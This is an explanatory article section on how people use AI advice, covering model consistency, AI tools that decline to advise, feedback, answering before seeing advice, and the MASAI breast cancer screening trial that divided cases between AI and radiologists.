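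The five best of the 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. They averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and related versions of a question. A tool that is right 97% of the time and makes its errors at random will get four answers in a row right 89% of the time, and 20 in a row only 54% of the time.

The models fail less often on ordinary questions than on this exam, because the team built it from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong. People would notice most of the exam failures immediately, but they may miss an equally careless mistake in advice about tax or drug doses.

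Kelly and colleagues found that 73% of wrong answers came from visual perception tasks. A user who knows this can check a model's readings of charts and photographs more carefully than its calculations from text.

Asking a model the same question again can also expose an error. The five best models solved at least one version of every question on at least one try, so their failures were mostly lapses. If a model is right 97% of the time and its lapses are random, two tries will disagree in about 6% of cases, and both will be wrong in fewer than one in 1,000. But a model may repeat the same mistake, for instance because it learned a false fact, so matching answers can still be wrong.

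### Tools that decline to answer

Developers can also make a tool withhold advice when it is unsure. In the example at the start of this section, a tool that gave no answer in the "unsure" cases would leave the user with the same 918 right answers and less to read. But if the user knew less, and the tool was right in 54 of those 90 disagreements instead of 36, withholding its advice would leave this user with 18 fewer right answers. A tool should therefore withhold advice in cases where the user is more likely to be right than the tool, and these cases differ between experts and novices.

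Declining to advise also affects how people treat the advice they do receive. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, October 2026) analysed the choices of 455 people who made eight financial decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Each decision had two good options, and the rest were clearly worse. Participants chose an option, saw a message from an AI, and could then change their choice. They never learned whether they had been right.

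One group received advice on every decision. The other group read that the AI would give advice only when it was likely to help, and on two decisions the AI displayed "No advice available". The researchers then measured how often people switched to the recommended option on the last two decisions, when both groups received advice.

| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes declined |
|---|---:|---:|
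| High opinion of their own financial skill (top 30%) | 38.2% switched | 53.3% switched |
| Everyone else | 73.4% switched | 68.1% switched |

The effect differed significantly between the two kinds of participant, although the fall among people with a lower opinion of their skill could be due to chance. How well participants chose before seeing advice did not predict how they responded when the AI gave none, so their response seems to have depended on how expert they felt.

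Sometimes declining to advise seems to have kept the self-rated experts from losing interest in the AI's advice. Among those whose first choice was wrong, acceptance fell from 57% to 41% over the session when the AI always advised, but rose slightly, from 61% to 67%, when it sometimes declined. These figures are based on only 182 decisions.

Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the effect to mental burden, since self-rated experts found the tasks less demanding when the AI sometimes declined to advise. But they estimate that the lower burden accounts for only 2.3 points of the 15-percentage-point difference in acceptance. Another possible reason is annoyance, because the AI that always advised sometimes recommended the other good option to people who had already picked a good one. The team found no sign that people who met more disagreement accepted less advice later, but with 115 self-rated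 experts in total, the study could have missed a modest effect.

The AI withheld advice at random, and all the advice it gave was good. A real tool that withheld its worst advice would be more accurate in the advice it gave, which could make abstention more valuable than it was here. But it would still give some bad advice, and experts who had become more willing to accept its recommendations might accept more of the bad ones too.

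### Learning how the advice turned out

Users can also learn from experience when to trust a tool, if they find out whether its advice was right. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 studies behind the 2024 meta-analysis of human-AI combinations. The typical study gave participants a single session of about 30 cases with no practice, and only ten studies told participants the right answers.

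The table shows the difference in performance, in standard deviations, between people working with AI and whichever of the two did better alone. A positive number means the combination did better.

| Studies | Results | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Without feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| With feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| With explanations but no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
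| With explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Feedback made the most difference when people also saw explanations, and no detectable difference when they didn't. This makes sense, because people who see both can learn which kinds of explanation tend to come with correct answers. A user might notice, for example, that a program for detecting fake reviews is usually right when it points to copied phrases and often wrong when it points to enthusiasm.

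The evidence is still tentative. Both estimates for studies with feedback are compatible with no benefit or with harm, and the more encouraging one rests on 24 results. None of the studies gave feedback to only some participants to test its effect, so the studies with feedback may have had better results for another reason, such as an easier task. On the other hand, most studies reported only average performance over the session, which would hide any improvement towards the end.

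People may also see errors and not change their behaviour enough. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, reviewed six studies, none of which formally analysed whether people's reliance tracked the system's accuracy. In the one study that deliberately exposed people to an AI's mistakes, their reported trust fell further than their reliance did. In the algorithm aversion experiments, by contrast, people who saw a model err often abandoned it.

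Outside the laboratory, feedback is often late, ambiguous or missing. A grower who sprays on a program's advice and harvests a good crop can't tell whether the crop would have been just as good without the spray. Even a grower who could tell, and who made three such decisions a year, would have only 30 results after ten years. A tool that is right 90% of the time would average 27 correct results out of 30, but a tool that is right only 80% of the time would get at least 27 about one time in eight. By then, the developers would probably have changed the software several times.

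Judges find out when someone they released is rearrested, but never what the people they detained would have done. Doctors often don't learn whether a diagnosis was correct, because the patient recovers anyway or goes elsewhere. Financial advisers may wait years to see how an investment performs. Practice on past cases with known answers could give people in these jobs some of the feedback they lack, but they would need new practice cases whenever their advisory software changed substantially.

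### Answering before seeing the advice

An older method is to make people commit to an answer before they see the tool's. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested it in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) with about 200 people, who chose ingredients to replace in meals to reduce carbohydrates, with suggestions from a simulated AI. Some participants had to answer before seeing the suggestion, some had to wait for it, and others had to ask for it. Together, these designs reduced acceptance of wrong advice more than explanations did. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and the benefit was greater for people who enjoy thinking hard.

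Answering first ensures that people have their own opinion to compare with the advice, but it gives them no new information about when the tool is wrong. This probably explains why, in the experiment on predicting re-arrests, it brought people closer to the right amount of reliance but made them slightly worse at choosing which advice to accept. The method should help most when the user has information the tool lacks. For example, a doctor who has just examined a patient might forget a symptom that doesn't fit the tool's diagnosis if she reads that diagnosis before making her own.

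It may also keep people in practice, though nobody has shown this. Keeping in practice would matter if the decline among the Polish endoscopists was real. A more certain benefit is a record of what the person would have decided without advice. An employer that also learns the right answers can use that record to measure whether its staff accept the right recommendations.

### Dividing the cases: the MASAI trial

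An organisation can use the tool's confidence to decide who handles which cases, instead of having the tool advise people on every case. This avoids some of the waste that occurs when people use advice poorly. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a trial in which doctors diagnosed written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, while the model alone scored 92%.

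The largest test of dividing cases comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening or to screening with AI. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

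The final results, which appeared in January 2026, include interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. These cancers tend to be more aggressive, so a good screening programme should have few of them.

| | With AI | Standard screening |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cancers detected at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
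| Share of cancers that screening detected (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. This is much better than American clinics' results with earlier detection software, which did not improve accuracy in routine use. But the Lund trial tested the division of cases and the marks on the images together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

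The evidence on interval cancers is weaker than that on workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial designed to show that AI would not increase the rate of these cancers by more than 20%. The results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more, so the trial met its goal, but the lower rate in the AI group could be due to chance.

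Screening detected 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, but that group had only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Most of the additional cancers would therefore not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm, and those women would have been treated unnecessarily. Such cancers would also inflate the measured sensitivity, because they count as successes for screening. As Sánchez notes, the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary diagnoses. A trial of nearly 700,000 women in England over three years may provide more evidence. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reported its launch in November.

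How much time AI saves depends heavily on how it is used. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, adding an AI reading to the usual ones found more cancers but raised workload by 6% and recalls for further tests by 11%. When the researchers modelled replacing one human reading with AI in some cases, workload fell by up to 44%, with one cancer missed. A more cautious version cut workload by 37% and missed none of the cancers that routine screening had found. Roy, Sossavi and Molière, in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, also found that sorting cases with AI roughly halved radiologists' workload without reducing detection. They warn that replacing the second radiologist in every case may only move the work to the meetings where staff settle disagreements.

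In MASAI, a radiologist still looked at every mammogram. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian study that considered letting AI clear the low-risk ones alone. The study estimated that this would reduce human reading by about 70% and miss 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. If screening normally finds five cancers per 1,000 women, that is one missed cancer for about every 7,400 women screened. Whether this is acceptable depends partly on what radiologists could do with the time saved.

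### Costs in time and acceptance

These methods require very different amounts of work. Suppose a person takes five minutes to decide a case alone and one more minute to read and consider advice.

| Arrangement for 1,000 cases | Person's time |
|---|---:|
| No advice | 83 hours |
| Person answers first, then sees advice on every case | 100 hours |
| Person answers first, and the tool declines to advise on 300 cases | 95 hours |
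| Tool decides 600 cases, and the person decides the other 400 without advice | 33 hours |

Asking users to answer before they see the software's advice can only add time, so it needs to prevent enough mistakes to justify the delay and annoyance. A statement of confidence takes almost no time to read, and it can save time if users stop checking answers that are very likely to be right. Feedback takes little of the user's time, but somebody has to find out what happened and report it.

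Dividing the cases saves the most time, and nobody has to be persuaded to accept advice on the cases the tool decides, but the organisation has to accept responsibility for those decisions. It also needs enough past cases with known outcomes to establish where the tool is reliable. A screening programme has enough such cases, unlike a single farm. Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have begun introducing AI in mammography screening. The trial's leader, Kristina Lång, considers this fairly easy because it mainly requires connecting the software to existing systems.

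If no one looks at the cases the tool decides, its errors may go unnoticed for a long time. The organisation can guard against this by sending a random 5% of these cases to a person who doesn't know the tool's answer. In the example, that would be 30 cases and two and a half hours of work. A total of 50,000 cases would produce 1,500 checks, enough to measure an error rate of 2% to within about 0.7 percentage points if the checks are accurate.
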